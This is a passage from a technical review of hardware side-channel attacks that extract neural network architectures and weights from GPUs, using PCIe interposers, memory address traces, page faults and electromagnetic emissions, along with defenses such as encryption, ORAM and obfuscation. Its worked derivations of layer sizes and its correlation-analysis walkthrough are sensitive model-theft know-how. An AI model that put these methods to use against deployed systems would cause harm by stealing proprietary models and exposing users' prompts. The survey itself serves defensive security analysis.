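The largest network in the experiments, VGG16, has about 60 MB of weights at four bytes each. Zhu and colleagues expected the method to work on models of any size, but their analyzer could store only 4 GB of traffic in each direction. Traffic from a larger version of VGG16, with about 500 MB of weights, slightly exceeded this limit because PCIe and the GPU add so much metadata.

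They mention a more powerful analyzer with 64 GB of memory. They also suggest recording the model in overlapping parts over several runs and joining the results, but the attacker would have to start each recording at exactly the right moment. They do not report testing either solution.

The captured traffic for a language model with 16 GB of weights would fit in 64 GB of storage if the overhead were modest, but not if the traffic were again eight times the size of the weights, or 128 GB. The overhead probably doesn't grow in proportion to the weights, since much of it came from the software starting up, but nobody appears to have measured it with an interposer on a model of this size.

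Jain and colleagues revisited Hermes in 2026 to test CloakLM, their software for hiding a model's layout in memory. They didn't have the recording hardware, so they logged each transfer in software and generated the packets an interposer would have captured. They used these packets to reconstruct a small network that sorts images into two classes. They also ran language models on their machines, but not in the Hermes test.

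When CloakLM shuffled the addresses of the layers, the accuracy of the stolen classifier fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. This is weaker evidence for the defense than it seems, because Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker relies on layers arriving in order and at neighboring addresses. The original attack instead follows the addresses in the launch commands, which must still point to the right weights after a shuffle for the model to work.

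Jain and colleagues acknowledge that launch data could reveal the order of the layers, but argue that this data is largely unavailable because modern servers use CUDA Graphs to launch many kernels together. However, the GPU receives a description of the graph before launch, and someone recording at startup could have captured it.

CloakLM can also fill the link with meaningless traffic. In tests, this increased the time needed to copy 48 GB out of a GPU from about 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. The traffic slows an attacker who needs bandwidth on the link, such as one reading GPU memory through it. It doesn't slow an interposer, which copies packets that are already passing, but at the 30 GB per second that CloakLM reached, the extra packets would fill a 64 GB analyzer in about two seconds.

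### When the observer has to be there

Hermes needs only one image, but the recording must include model loading, because the attack finds the weights in the commands that upload them.

Consider a language model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. Its weights take up

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB.

Jain and colleagues saw traffic peak at 6 GB per second when a server loaded its model. At that rate, 16 GB of weights would take about 2.7 seconds to transfer, compared with half a second at the full 32 GB per second of the link in their machines. With payloads of 512 bytes, the transfer needs at least 31 million packets.

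After the weights are loaded, the link carries mostly commands and tokens. A 1,000-token prompt takes up 8 KB, one two-millionth of the size of the weights. Jain and colleagues put the token traffic during inference on the order of megabytes, which is still far smaller than the weights. An observer who arrives after loading could record a million requests without capturing any weights. If the link was unencrypted, however, they could read the prompts and answers, which would put users at risk.

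A server that loads its model once and then runs for months therefore exposes its weights to interception for only a few seconds. This offers limited protection, because fitting an interposer in a normal slot generally requires shutting the machine down and removing the GPU. When the machine restarts, it reloads the model through the interposer. The owner of a device or a customer with a licensed model can restart the machine at any time. In a data center, a technician would need an excuse for the interruption or would have to wait for maintenance, so an unexplained restart deserves an operator's attention.

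Servers that load weights repeatedly give an observer many more chances to capture them. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) tested a machine with one H100 that served several language models by swapping them in and out of GPU memory. Every swap sends a full set of weights across the link, so an interposer that missed the first load could catch a later one. The same would be true of a server that loads small sets of fine-tuned weights on demand, and those weights might be the only part of the model that isn't public.

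Large servers make interception harder in other ways. If a model is split across several GPUs, each link carries only the weights its GPU needs, so one interposer captures only part of the model. The GPUs may not plug into ordinary slots either. Gu and colleagues worked on a server with eight H100 SXM5 modules, which plug into a shared board, so an interposer made for a graphics card wouldn't fit them.

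### What remains visible after encryption

Zhu and colleagues thought encryption would be hard to add as a defense because ordinary GPUs couldn't decrypt the traffic. NVIDIA has since built decryption into its data-center GPUs, starting with the H100. In their confidential computing mode, both bulk copies and kernel submissions cross PCIe encrypted, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

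An observer with an interposer on an encrypted link could still record every packet, but couldn't read the weights, prompts or answers, match kernel code against a database, or follow addresses from one launch to the next. Hermes depends on all of these, so encryption stops it even if the observer is present during loading.

The evidence for this protection is stronger for data returning from the GPU than for kernel arguments and launch settings. The Blackwell benchmark recorded NVIDIA's software decrypting data as it came back from the GPU. Gu and colleagues, who examined an H100, saw the CUDA software obtain encryption keys, but because that software is closed-source, they could only infer how it protects kernel arguments and launch settings.

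Encrypting the data doesn't conceal that a transfer took place. NVIDIA's software encrypts the data in memory, but the data then travels in ordinary PCIe packets whose headers an interposer can read. The software divides large copies into pieces, but an observer could still work out the total size by counting them. In the Blackwell benchmark, 8.25 GiB of traffic from the GPU led to 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each. If loading a model uses pieces of the same size, 16 GB of weights would need about 31,000 of them.

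That total is enough to distinguish many public models. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, differ by 1.6 GB, or about 3,000 pieces. The total isn't enough to distinguish two fine-tuned versions of the same model, because fine-tuning usually changes the values of the weights but not their number.

Gu and colleagues found further metadata in the messages between the driver and the processor that manages the GPU. The software encrypts the body of each message but not the header, which includes a sequence number and a count of the message's parts. They report that a count above one can reveal the type of command with high accuracy. They also timed 4,394 small transfers on this path. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the 8 to 256 byte range. These messages are for managing the GPU, so they reveal less about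 a model than its kernel launches would.

The PCIe standard has its own link encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption. Version 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the packet header as well. This can hide some or most of the address, but the information needed to deliver the packet stays readable, according to *Partial Header Encryption In Integrity And Data Encryption For PCIe*, a Semiconductor Engineering article about products from the chip-design company Cadence.

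In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center warned in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* of flaws that could let an attacker with local access influence the data a device receives. The warning concerns manipulation of the traffic rather than eavesdropping. The standard's publishers have issued a correction, but hardware and firmware need updates to apply it.

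Timing can reveal something about an encrypted input. *Telekine* (2020) demonstrated an attack that classified images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, using only the timing of the GPU kernels that processed them. With two classes of image, the attack was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. The attack measured the timings in software on the host. An interposer might obtain similar timings if it could tell where each kernel starts and ends in the encrypted traffic, which is harder when the software launches many kernels at once.

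*Telekine* defends against this by making the traffic look the same whatever the input. The system sends fixed-size messages at a fixed rate and adds dummy messages when it has nothing to send. Training image models this way took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected machine with its own GPU.

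## What memory addresses reveal

Encrypting the PCIe link stops an observer from reading a model on its way into the GPU. But once the model is running, most traffic is between the GPU chip and its memory.

Every access to memory includes a command to read or write, an address, and the data. Encryption scrambles only the data, because an ordinary memory chip has no key and needs an address it can use to find the right cells. When the GPU writes to a location and later reads it back, the same address appears twice, whatever value is stored there. Someone who records the addresses can measure how much each kernel reads and writes and see when one kernel uses another's results, but learns none of the values.

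Hu, Liang and colleagues built an attack using this kind of information in *DeepSniffer* (2020), the version of their 2019 preprint published at the ASPLOS conference. Their assumption that the attacker can't read the data is cautious, because GPU memory is normally unencrypted. Jain and colleagues point out that even in confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's GPUs restrict who can read the memory but don't encrypt it. Recording addresses is also more practical, according to Hu and colleagues, because in GDDR5, the type of memory on their card, the address signals run at a lower frequency than the data signals.

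### From kernels to layers

DeepSniffer's attacker watches the PCIe link and the memory bus at once, which gives four main measurements for each kernel.

| Measurement | Source | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | PCIe link | Amount of computation |
| Read volume | Memory bus | Size of the inputs and weights |
| Write volume | Memory bus | Size of the output |
| Read-after-write distance | Addresses on the memory bus | How many kernels ago the GPU wrote the data that this kernel reads |

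The distance is 1 if a kernel uses only the output of the kernel just before it. It is larger where a shortcut rejoins the main path of the network. If a kernel reads several earlier outputs, DeepSniffer uses the largest distance.

These measurements often fit more than one type of layer. For example, batch normalization rescales a layer's values and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, but both write as much data as they read. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel by its measurements alone, they got about 30% wrong on average, and about half in networks with complex connections.

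A layer can be hard to identify on its own, just as a single sound in speech recognition can be ambiguous until the listener hears the words around it. Layers follow one another in typical patterns, so the neighboring layers help identify an ambiguous one. A fully connected layer, which multiplies all its inputs by a matrix, rarely comes straight after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row add little. A ReLU usually comes between them.

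Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a speech recognition model. Its first part is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which reads the measurements in order and estimates how likely each kernel is to belong to each of seven layer types. The second part, a decoder called CTC, searches for the most probable sequence of layers. It can merge several kernels into one layer, which matters because a convolution may run as many kernels. Training minimizes

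−log P(correct layer sequence | measurements),

so the model improves as it assigns the correct sequence a higher probability. For the preparation phase, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, trained on 80% of them and used the rest for validation.

The error rate for each result is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct it, divided by the true number of layers. Two corrections in a network of 50 layers give an error rate of 0.04. The error rate was 0.017 for VGG19, 0.040 for ResNet34, 0.068 for ResNet152 and 0.144 for NASNet, a large network designed by automated search. Context helped most where the connections were complex, cutting the average error rate from 0.5 to 0.104.

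DeepSniffer uses memory addresses to work out how a network's layers connect, which a list of layers doesn't show. Intermediate results are the only data that the GPU both writes and reads during inference, since it only reads the weights and the input image. So if layer 9 reads an address that layer 4 wrote, layer 4 must feed layer 9. One matching address is enough, so the attacker doesn't need a complete trace. Without addresses, DeepSniffer can reconstruct only networks whose layers form a simple chain.

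The last step is to estimate the layer sizes. Less than 2% of the input to ReLU kernels was in the cache, so the amount of data they read from memory was almost exactly the size of that input. This also gives the output size of the previous layer and the input size of the next layer. The estimates were up to 98% accurate for most layer types, but worse for fully connected layers, whose smaller inputs were more likely to stay in the cache.

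### Using the copied architecture

Hu and colleagues then tested whether an extracted architecture helps an attacker fool the original model. They tried to make ResNet18 give a specific wrong answer, which is harder than causing just any error. They used sets of four substitute networks to create the altered images, starting from 100 photographs in each of 10 categories.

| Substitute networks | Success rate |
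|---|---|
| Mixed designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Extracted architectures | 75.9% |

The extracted architectures were evidently good enough for this purpose, even though they lacked one normalization layer, had one extra ReLU, and used layer sizes that Hu and colleagues chose at random from those that fit the measurements.

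The paper's abstract compares a success rate of 75.9% with a range of 14.6% to 25.5%, which it describes as the result without knowledge of the architecture. But ResNet is a very common design, and an attacker who guessed that the victim was a ResNet would have succeeded 43% of the time. Full extraction improved on that guess by about 33 percentage points, on one victim network.

### The traces came from a profiler

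Hu and colleagues state in their 2019 preprint that they used nvprof, NVIDIA's profiler at the time, to "emulate bus snooping" on a Tesla K40 GPU. They didn't attach a probe to a memory bus. The ASPLOS version names the GPU's performance counters as the source of the durations and the read and write volumes.

The source of the addresses is less clear. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues list memory request traces among the data nvprof provides, but performance counters normally report totals rather than individual addresses. In the ASPLOS version, they don't name a source for the addresses. So it isn't clear whether they measured the read-after-write distances or worked them out from networks they already knew.

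The experiments show that accurate totals for each kernel are enough to recover most of a layer sequence, but they don't settle whether a physical attacker could get those totals. Hu and colleagues call bus snooping practical and cheap, and cite earlier tools for recording memory traffic. However, GDDR5 chips are soldered to the graphics card, whereas a server's main memory sits in sockets that can hold an interposer. In data-center GPUs such as the H100, the memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there are no exposed lines to probe.

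When Hu and colleagues raised the random noise in the measurements from 5% to 30%, the method's error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16. This suggests that moderately inaccurate volumes would still be useful. But a real probe could fail in other ways, such as missing some of the memory chips or failing to detect where one kernel ends and the next begins. CUDA Graphs make the second problem more likely.

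### One layer, step by step

A single convolution layer shows how much the volumes can reveal. Suppose that it has 3×3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, and works on a map of 56×56 points. Each value is a 16-bit number, which takes 2 bytes. The sizes are:

- Input: 56 × 56 × 64 × 2 = 401,408 bytes
- Weights: 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes
- Output: 56 × 56 × 128 × 2 = 802,816 bytes

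Under ideal conditions, the GPU reads the input and weights once and writes the output once, so the bus carries 548,864 bytes of reads and 802,816 bytes of writes. An observer can use the addresses to tell input reads from weight reads, because an earlier layer wrote the input during the same inference, while the weights were only read.

The observer doesn't know the filter width K, the number of input channels C, the number of output channels D or the map width W. Assume that the filter and map are square and that the map keeps its size, as is common. Dividing each volume by 2 bytes gives three equations:

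- W² × C = 200,704
- K² × C × D = 73,728
- W² × D = 401,408

The third number is twice the first, so D = 2C. Putting this into the second equation gives 2 × K² × C² = 73,728, so (K × C)² = 36,864. The square root is 192, so **the filter width times the number of input channels must equal 192**.

Several pairs of whole numbers multiply to 192, but the first equation rules out most of them because the map width must also be a whole number.

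| Filter width K | Input channels C | Map width W | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 32.3 | No |
| 2 | 96 | 45.7 | No |
| 3 | 64 | 56 | Yes |
| 4 | 48 | 64.7 | No |
| 6 | 32 | 79.2 | No |
| 8 | 24 | 91.4 | No |
| 12 | 16 | 112 | Only with a 12×12 filter |

The common filter widths 5 and 7 don't divide 192. The only widths above 12 that work are 48 and 192. Image networks hardly ever use filters of width 12 or more, which leaves 3×3 filters with 64 input channels and 128 output channels.

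The observer also has to know how many bytes each value takes, but a wrong guess would be easy to notice. With 4 bytes per value, K × C would be about 135.8, which is impossible.

DeepSniffer uses a looser method, trying common filter widths and accepting any combination that fits the sizes of the inputs and outputs. Without the weight volume, a 3×3 filter and a 5×5 filter can look the same, because adding a border of zeros can keep the map at 56×56 in both cases. Hu and colleagues avoided relying on exact volumes because these are hard to get on a GPU. The earlier ReverseCNN attack did rely on them, but it targeted specialized accelerator chips and assumed that all the weights and intermediate results were visible on the memory bus.

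### Why real volumes are less tidy

A cache can hide part of the traffic. If a quarter of the example layer's input were still in the cache, an observer would see only 301,056 bytes of input on the bus and calculate K × C as about 166 instead of 192. The observer can avoid this error by using the previous layer's writes, if they reached memory. But the example layer's input, weights and output total only 1.35 MB, and the H100 has a 50 MB level-2 cache, so much of that data might never appear on the bus.

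Memory traffic can also exceed the size of the data. If the cache is too small, a kernel may read the same values from memory several times. Some convolution methods also write temporary copies. For example, im2col copies the patch of input under each position of the filter, so a 3×3 filter turns 401,408 bytes of input into about 3.6 MB.

Fused kernels remove some of the evidence. If the software combines a convolution, its normalization and its ReLU in one kernel, the intermediate values stay on the chip, and DeepSniffer has no separate ReLU kernels from which to estimate sizes.

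Batching, in which the GPU processes several inputs together, multiplies the input and output volumes but not the weights. K × C is still 192, because both volumes grow by the same factor. But the map size becomes ambiguous, because four images with 56×56 maps produce the same volumes as one image with a 112×112 map. The size of the original copy over PCIe could settle this if the observer knows how large one image is.

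Hu and colleagues tested only image networks. When a language model generates text for one user, the input to each matrix multiplication is only a few kilobytes and will probably stay in the cache, where an observer can't see it. The weights are too large for the cache, so the observer can still measure their volume, but this gives only the number of rows times the number of columns. For example, the combined multiplication before attention in Llama-3-8B uses a 4,096 by 6,144 matrix, which takes up the same space as a 3,072 by 8,192 matrix. An observer could compare the total with the published sizes of known models, but would have trouble reconstructing an unfamiliar model this way.

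### Pages that move between CPU and GPU

Unified memory makes some of this activity visible on the PCIe link. It gives a program one set of addresses for both CPU and GPU memory, so the programmer doesn't have to copy data between them. If the GPU tries to access a page (a fixed-size block of memory) that isn't in its own memory, it raises a page fault. The driver on the CPU handles the fault and moves the page if it holds data the GPU needs.

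Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, used these events in an attack called UMProbe. They recorded how long each layer's page faults took, how long its data took to move, and how much data moved. Different types of layer left different patterns:

| Layer | Page faults | Data moves to the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution or fully connected | Yes | Yes, mostly weights |
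| Pooling (shrinks the map) or shortcut | Yes | No |
| Normalization or ReLU | No | No |

A convolution causes faults when it first uses the space for its output and again when it first needs its weights. A pooling layer needs new space but has no weights. Normalization and ReLU work on data that is already in GPU memory.

The amount of data moved nearly equaled the size of the weights. In the framework that Wang and colleagues used, each value takes 4 bytes, so the 3×3 layer in the example above would move about 295 KB. The observer gets this number without having to separate weight reads from other reads.

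Wang and colleagues also found that unified memory makes DeepSniffer's measurements less useful. They scored each measurement by dividing its variation between layers by its variation between repeated runs, so a high score means the measurement separates layers reliably. The amount of data moved scored 437, compared with 17 for kernel duration and 3 for reads from GPU memory.

UMProbe got about 50% of the layer sequence right when it used only the fault times or only the amount of data moved. Its accuracy was at least 80% on smaller networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 when it used all three page measurements. It reached about 95% on average only when Wang and colleagues added read and write counts from the GPU's level-2 cache, which helped separate normalization from ReLU.

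The 95% result therefore assumes an attacker with two kinds of access. Someone with an interposer could record page movements on the PCIe link but couldn't see activity in the cache. Wang and colleagues propose that the attacker also run a spy program on the same GPU to estimate cache activity. Like Hu and colleagues, they emulated the observations with performance counters, in this case on a Titan RTX. They didn't physically carry out either part of the attack.

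An administrator can log every page fault, because the driver on the host handles them all. A local user with permission to profile may be able to read the same events from profiling counters. Co-tenants have to infer page movements from delays in their own programs.

Timing also limits the attack. A page normally causes a fault the first time the GPU uses it, then stays in GPU memory. An observer who misses the first request after startup may see few further faults unless the GPU runs short of memory and moves pages out. Wang and colleagues present the attack as a threat to edge devices, but many of those have an integrated GPU, so their pages don't cross a PCIe link.

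### Hiding the addresses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is the most thorough defense against address traces. In a common design, each request reads a group of blocks, only one of which the program needs. The system then re-encrypts the blocks and writes them back, with the needed block assigned to a new random location. An observer can't tell whether two requests were for the same data, so the trace no longer reveals read-after-write links.

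Hu and colleagues put ORAM's overhead at up to ten times the memory bandwidth. At that upper limit, Llama-3.1-8B, which reads about 16 GB of weights per token, would need 160 GB of memory traffic per token. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so each token would take at least 48 milliseconds, about three times what Chen measured without protection. Standard ORAM doesn't hide the number of requests, so large layers would still produce more traffic than small ones unless the system added padding.

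Random memory traffic adds less overhead, but DeepSniffer's noise test suggests that it provides little protection. Hu and colleagues think fake read-after-write patterns are more promising because they would create false connections between layers, but they didn't test this.

### Changing the network's structure

Another approach is to make the observer recover the wrong architecture. *NeurObfuscator* changes a network's structure and the way it runs without changing its outputs. It can split one convolution into two smaller ones and join their results, insert a layer that passes its input on unchanged, or add a branch whose weights are all zero, so that it contributes nothing to the output. An automated search picks the combination of changes that most disrupts an extraction attack within a chosen limit on extra running time.

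On ResNet-18, changes that added 2% to the running time raised the layer error rate to 2.44, equivalent to 44 wrong layers. The rate can exceed 1 because the observer finds many layers that weren't in the original. A different set of changes, which added the same running time, disguised layer sizes. A convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels, like the one in the worked example, appeared to have 207 input and 93 output channels.

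Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, showed that an attacker can undo much of this disguise, because the search tends to make similar changes to similar networks. They ran the tool on networks they had generated themselves, then trained a translation model to turn each disguised sequence of layers back into the original. This reduced the average error rate from 0.62 to 0.20 on 200 new random networks, and from 0.64 to 0.31 on four standard image networks.

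The attacker needs a copy of the obfuscation tool and privileged access to a profiler on the victim's GPU. Keeping the tool private would make the attack harder, at least until someone obtained a copy.

The recovered architecture had mixed practical value. A copy of VGG-11 built from it was only 1.4% less accurate than the original, while a copy of the disguised version learned almost nothing. Using the recovered architecture to prepare altered images raised the rate at which they fooled the victim from 0.3% to 75%. Images prepared on ResNet-34, a public network, fooled the same victim 88% of the time, so the attacker didn't need a stolen architecture for this attack.

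Ahmadi and colleagues proposed ReDLock to counter their own attack, NeuroUnlock. ReDLock chooses the changes at random, which leaves the attack less of a pattern to learn. Against ReDLock, NeuroUnlock reduced the error rate only from 0.74 to 0.60 on random networks, but the defense roughly doubled running time. NeurObfuscator made the same networks 37% slower on average, far more than the 2% its paper reported for ResNet-18.

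### Moving the weights around

CloakLM shuffles the addresses of a network's layers and scatters each layer's weights across separate physical pages, without changing the network itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the share of neighboring addresses that were also neighbors in physical memory from 91% to 2%. Jain and colleagues' method of rebuilding models from a copy of GPU memory had worked at up to 11 GB within eight hours. With CloakLM running, it failed even at 64 MB in the same amount of time.

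Each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown between shuffles, and overall performance stayed stable when they shuffled once every 1,500 steps. The optional dummy traffic on the PCIe link added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model.

CloakLM protects the weights from someone who has a raw copy of memory but doesn't know how to put the pages in order. It doesn't protect them from an administrator, who can look up where each page went, and Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude that case. It also isn't meant to hide the architecture. Moving the weights doesn't change how much each kernel reads or how long it runs, and the intermediate results still pass from one layer to the next, so the measurements that DeepSniffer uses would be largely unaffected.

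## Electromagnetic emissions from millimetres to metres

A GPU gives off electromagnetic fields, which a coil or an antenna can record without the permission that a profiler needs and without the contact with the machine's wiring that a bus probe needs. The fields are strongest at the chip, so what an observer can learn depends heavily on how close they are to it.

### Why a working GPU radiates

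Transistors draw a short pulse of current whenever they switch, and changing currents produce changing electric and magnetic fields. The fields around a GPU therefore vary with its workload. A large convolution keeps most of the chip busy and draws a high current, which drops sharply while the GPU waits for the last threads to finish before starting the next kernel. A sensor beside the power cable can pick up these changes. Software power readings also track the load, but they require access to the machine.

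Changes this slow don't travel far by themselves, but the GPU's clocks can carry them across a room. A clock is a regular signal that keeps the parts of a chip in step, and the wiring around it acts as an unintended antenna. The GPU's activity changes the strength of the emitted clock signal, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues describe the signal as

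s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft + φ),

where f is the clock's frequency, φ is its phase and A(t) is its strength at time t. A receiver tuned to f can remove the clock and keep A(t), the part that depends on the workload.

A GPU's clocks reveal different things about its workload. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) used the memory clock, whose signal strengthens and weakens as the GPU reads and writes. Each type of layer uses memory differently, so this signal is good for recovering a model's architecture. The core clock drives the arithmetic units, so its signal is more likely to vary with the numbers they multiply. Horvath and colleagues wanted to recover weights, so they used the core clock even though the memory clock's signal was much stronger.

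Manufacturers vary the frequency of these clocks slightly to meet limits on radio interference. This spreads the energy over a wider band but doesn't remove it. Liang and colleagues measured the pattern of variation on a GPU of their own and used it to recombine the spread energy.

### Near field and far field

Close to an emitter, in the near field, the fields are strong but fade quickly with distance. Beyond that, in the far field, energy travels outward as radio waves, and its intensity falls with the square of the distance. An antenna at five meters receives about 1/25 of the power it would receive at one meter. A common formula puts the boundary at

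R = 2D²/λ,

where D is the largest dimension of the emitter and λ is the wavelength.

The GPU in the far-field part of *Kraken* has a die (the piece of silicon itself) about 2.5 cm across and a core clock of 2.565 GHz. Dividing the speed of light by this frequency gives the wavelength:

- λ = (3 × 10⁸) / (2.565 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.12 m
- R = 2 × 0.025² / 0.12 ≈ 0.0104 m, or about 1 cm

By this calculation, an antenna 25 cm away is well into the far field. But Horvath and colleagues caution that the die may not be the part that radiates, and because the formula squares D, a different radiating part could move the boundary considerably. If a whole graphics card 30 cm long acted as the antenna, R would be about 1.5 meters, and all their recordings would be in the near field. The actual distance and any obstacles are therefore a better guide to the threat than the label "far field".

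### Detection, architecture and parameters

Studies of GPU emissions make three kinds of claims, which need different amounts of evidence: that a signal depends on a secret at all, that it reveals a model's architecture, and that it reveals the model's parameters.

The usual way to detect a dependence is a "fixed versus random" test. Researchers record one set of traces with a weight held at the same value and another set in which they keep changing it. At each moment in the traces, they compare the two averages:

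t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average signal in each set, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. For a given difference, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a long experiment can detect differences far too small to identify a weight. The test also requires control over the weight, which an attacker doesn't have.

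Long traces can also produce false alarms. Some traces in *BarraCUDA* had 400,000 points. If the points were independent, about three would exceed the threshold by chance. Horvath and colleagues therefore checked some of their detections by another method.

Recovering a model's architecture is harder than detecting a workload, but each layer keeps the GPU busy long enough to leave a visible stretch of signal, and one recording can be enough. Recovering parameters is much harder because the attacker has to find individual numbers, each of which affects only a few of the thousands of operations running at once.

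*BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* recover parameters by correlation analysis, a form of the differential power analysis described earlier. The GPU can't compute a long sum in one step, so it keeps a running total in a register and adds a few products at a time. The chip uses slightly more energy when more bits in the register flip, so the attacker predicts the number of flips for each possible weight.

Suppose the register holds 5, and the GPU adds a known input multiplied by a secret weight. With an input of 1 and a weight of 2, the total goes from 5 to 7, or from 0101 to 0111 in binary, so one bit flips. The table compares two candidate weights using invented measurements.

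| Known input | Flips if the weight is 2 | Flips if the weight is 4 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.1 |

The correlation with the measurements is 0.99 for a weight of 2 and 0.15 for a weight of 4, so the attacker would choose 2. On a real GPU, other threads mask most of the signal, so even the correct guess correlates only weakly and the attacker needs many traces. Researchers report the correct value's rank among the candidates, where rank 0 means it came first and rank 4 means four wrong values came ahead of it. A mistake in one weight also affects later weights, because the attacker needs the previous total to predict the next one.

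### Probes at the chip

Measuring from the shortest distances requires the access of a device owner or technician. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, held a probe over the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running AI in devices. They recorded the chip's emissions while it ran 15 well-known image networks, and trained a classifier to identify the network from a single recording. The classifier was right for 99% of 900 test recordings, compared with about 7% for guessing.

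The conditions favored the attacker, who knew that the network was one of the 15 and used the same board for preparation and attack. The researchers also slowed the GPU to 76 MHz (its maximum is 920 MHz), and the board signaled the recorder just before each inference. Changing a network's weights hardly affected the recordings, which helps an attacker who wants only the architecture but also suggests that the signal from a single weight is very faint.

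In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues targeted the weights of neural networks running on a Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They knew the architecture, removed the heatsinks, and used an identical device with weights they chose to learn when each sum appears in the traces. Some of the best signals came from power-supply capacitors next to the chip.

The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image network, filled with random weights. On the Jetson Nano, the attack recovered 9,564 parameters of 16 bits each from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the Orin Nano, it recovered 316 parameters of 8 bits each from the first layer, using up to 3 million traces.

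The 9,564 parameters are less than 0.2% of the roughly 5.3 million in the standard EfficientNet-B0. Calculating each 16-bit weight took about six minutes once the traces were ready. At that rate, 5.3 million weights would take one GPU about 60 years, or a thousand GPUs about three weeks. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting the full model was beyond their own computers but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

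Deeper layers with 8-bit weights are harder to attack because each sum mixes four weights, which the attacker must guess together unless three of the four inputs are zero. An attacker can set the first layer's inputs directly but can influence later layers' inputs only through the layers before them. Horvath and colleagues suggest solving equations to find images that produce the needed zeros, or collecting many traces and keeping those where the right inputs are zero, but they didn't demonstrate either method.

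In the near-field part of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Orin Nano again and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Unlike *BarraCUDA*, this attack targeted the GPU's Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units that most large models rely on.

Two improvements made the attack more efficient. GPU threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and the threads in a warp often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time. *Kraken* therefore adds up the predicted bit flips for 16 results that depend on the same weight, instead of predicting them for only one thread. The network also reuses each weight as its filter slides across the image, so an attacker can combine several parts of one trace.

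*Kraken* gives the average number of traces this took as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The lowest figure, about 10,000, is for one weight after combining three parts of the trace, so it doesn't apply to the whole layer.

The *BarraCUDA* preprint reports an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. *Kraken* says that *BarraCUDA* needed millions, but that applies only to its hardest weights and to the 16-bit ones. The average improvement in *Kraken* is therefore between none and threefold, although its hardware was busier and had a clock almost 50% faster.

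### A sensor on the power cable

Anyone who can reach a graphics card's power cable can observe the card's workload without opening the chip's cooling system. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of this cable. The sensor picks up the changing load of whole kernels, with a sharp drop between one step of the network and the next, but it is far too slow to follow individual multiplications.

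They recorded 500 networks and trained a classifier to label each moment of the signal with the step that was running. It labelled 96.8% of moments correctly on a Titan V, a high-end workstation card. About 75% of the moments belonged to convolutions, so a classifier that always answered "convolution" would get that share right. The trained classifier did much worse on short and rare steps. When it reported average pooling, for example, it was right only 37% of the time.

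The reconstructed sequences are a better test because each step counts once, however long it lasts. The attack recovered 40 of the 64 test networks without an error in the order or type of steps. Repairing a sequence took an average of 0.118 corrections per step, or about 12 for a network of 100 steps.

Further networks estimated the size of each layer. Maia and colleagues then adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input, which rules out many small errors. Trained from scratch, the reconstructed networks did about as well as the originals. A copy of ResNet-101 classified 91.9% of test images correctly, and the original 91.6%. The copies had to be trained because the cable signal depends on the type of operation, not on the values, and so did not reveal the weights.

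The attacker needs to know the size of the inputs but not their content. The GPU also has to process enough data at once to produce a steady signal, which for networks with large images meant batches of about 64 to 96. An attacker who can't send requests would have to wait for a batch that large.

Preparation also worked on a second card of the same model, where 94.5% of the labels were correct. When the victim's GPU model was missing from the training data, accuracy ranged from 61% for an old card to 94% for one closely related to models in the data.

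### A language model at up to one meter

In the far-field part of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model, on an RTX 4090 consumer card. They used an antenna to record the card's electromagnetic emissions from 25 cm in open air and from 100 cm through glass.

Some metadata was easy to see. Each output token produced its own block of signal, so an observer could count the tokens in an answer. Larger batches made each block longer, though not proportionally.

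The evidence on weights mainly shows that leakage can be detected. Fixed-versus-random tests with 300,000 traces found moments when the signal depended on a single weight in the first layer. A similar test with 50,000 traces found that the signal depended on the inputs.

Horvath and colleagues also tried to recover weights, under assumptions that made the attack much easier. Eight weights contribute to each sum in this model, and they assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them. They also limited the eighth to the 5,106 values that occur within the first layer's range. They then recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 known inputs, or 2 million traces in all, and attacked one weight in each of the three matrices used to prepare for attention.

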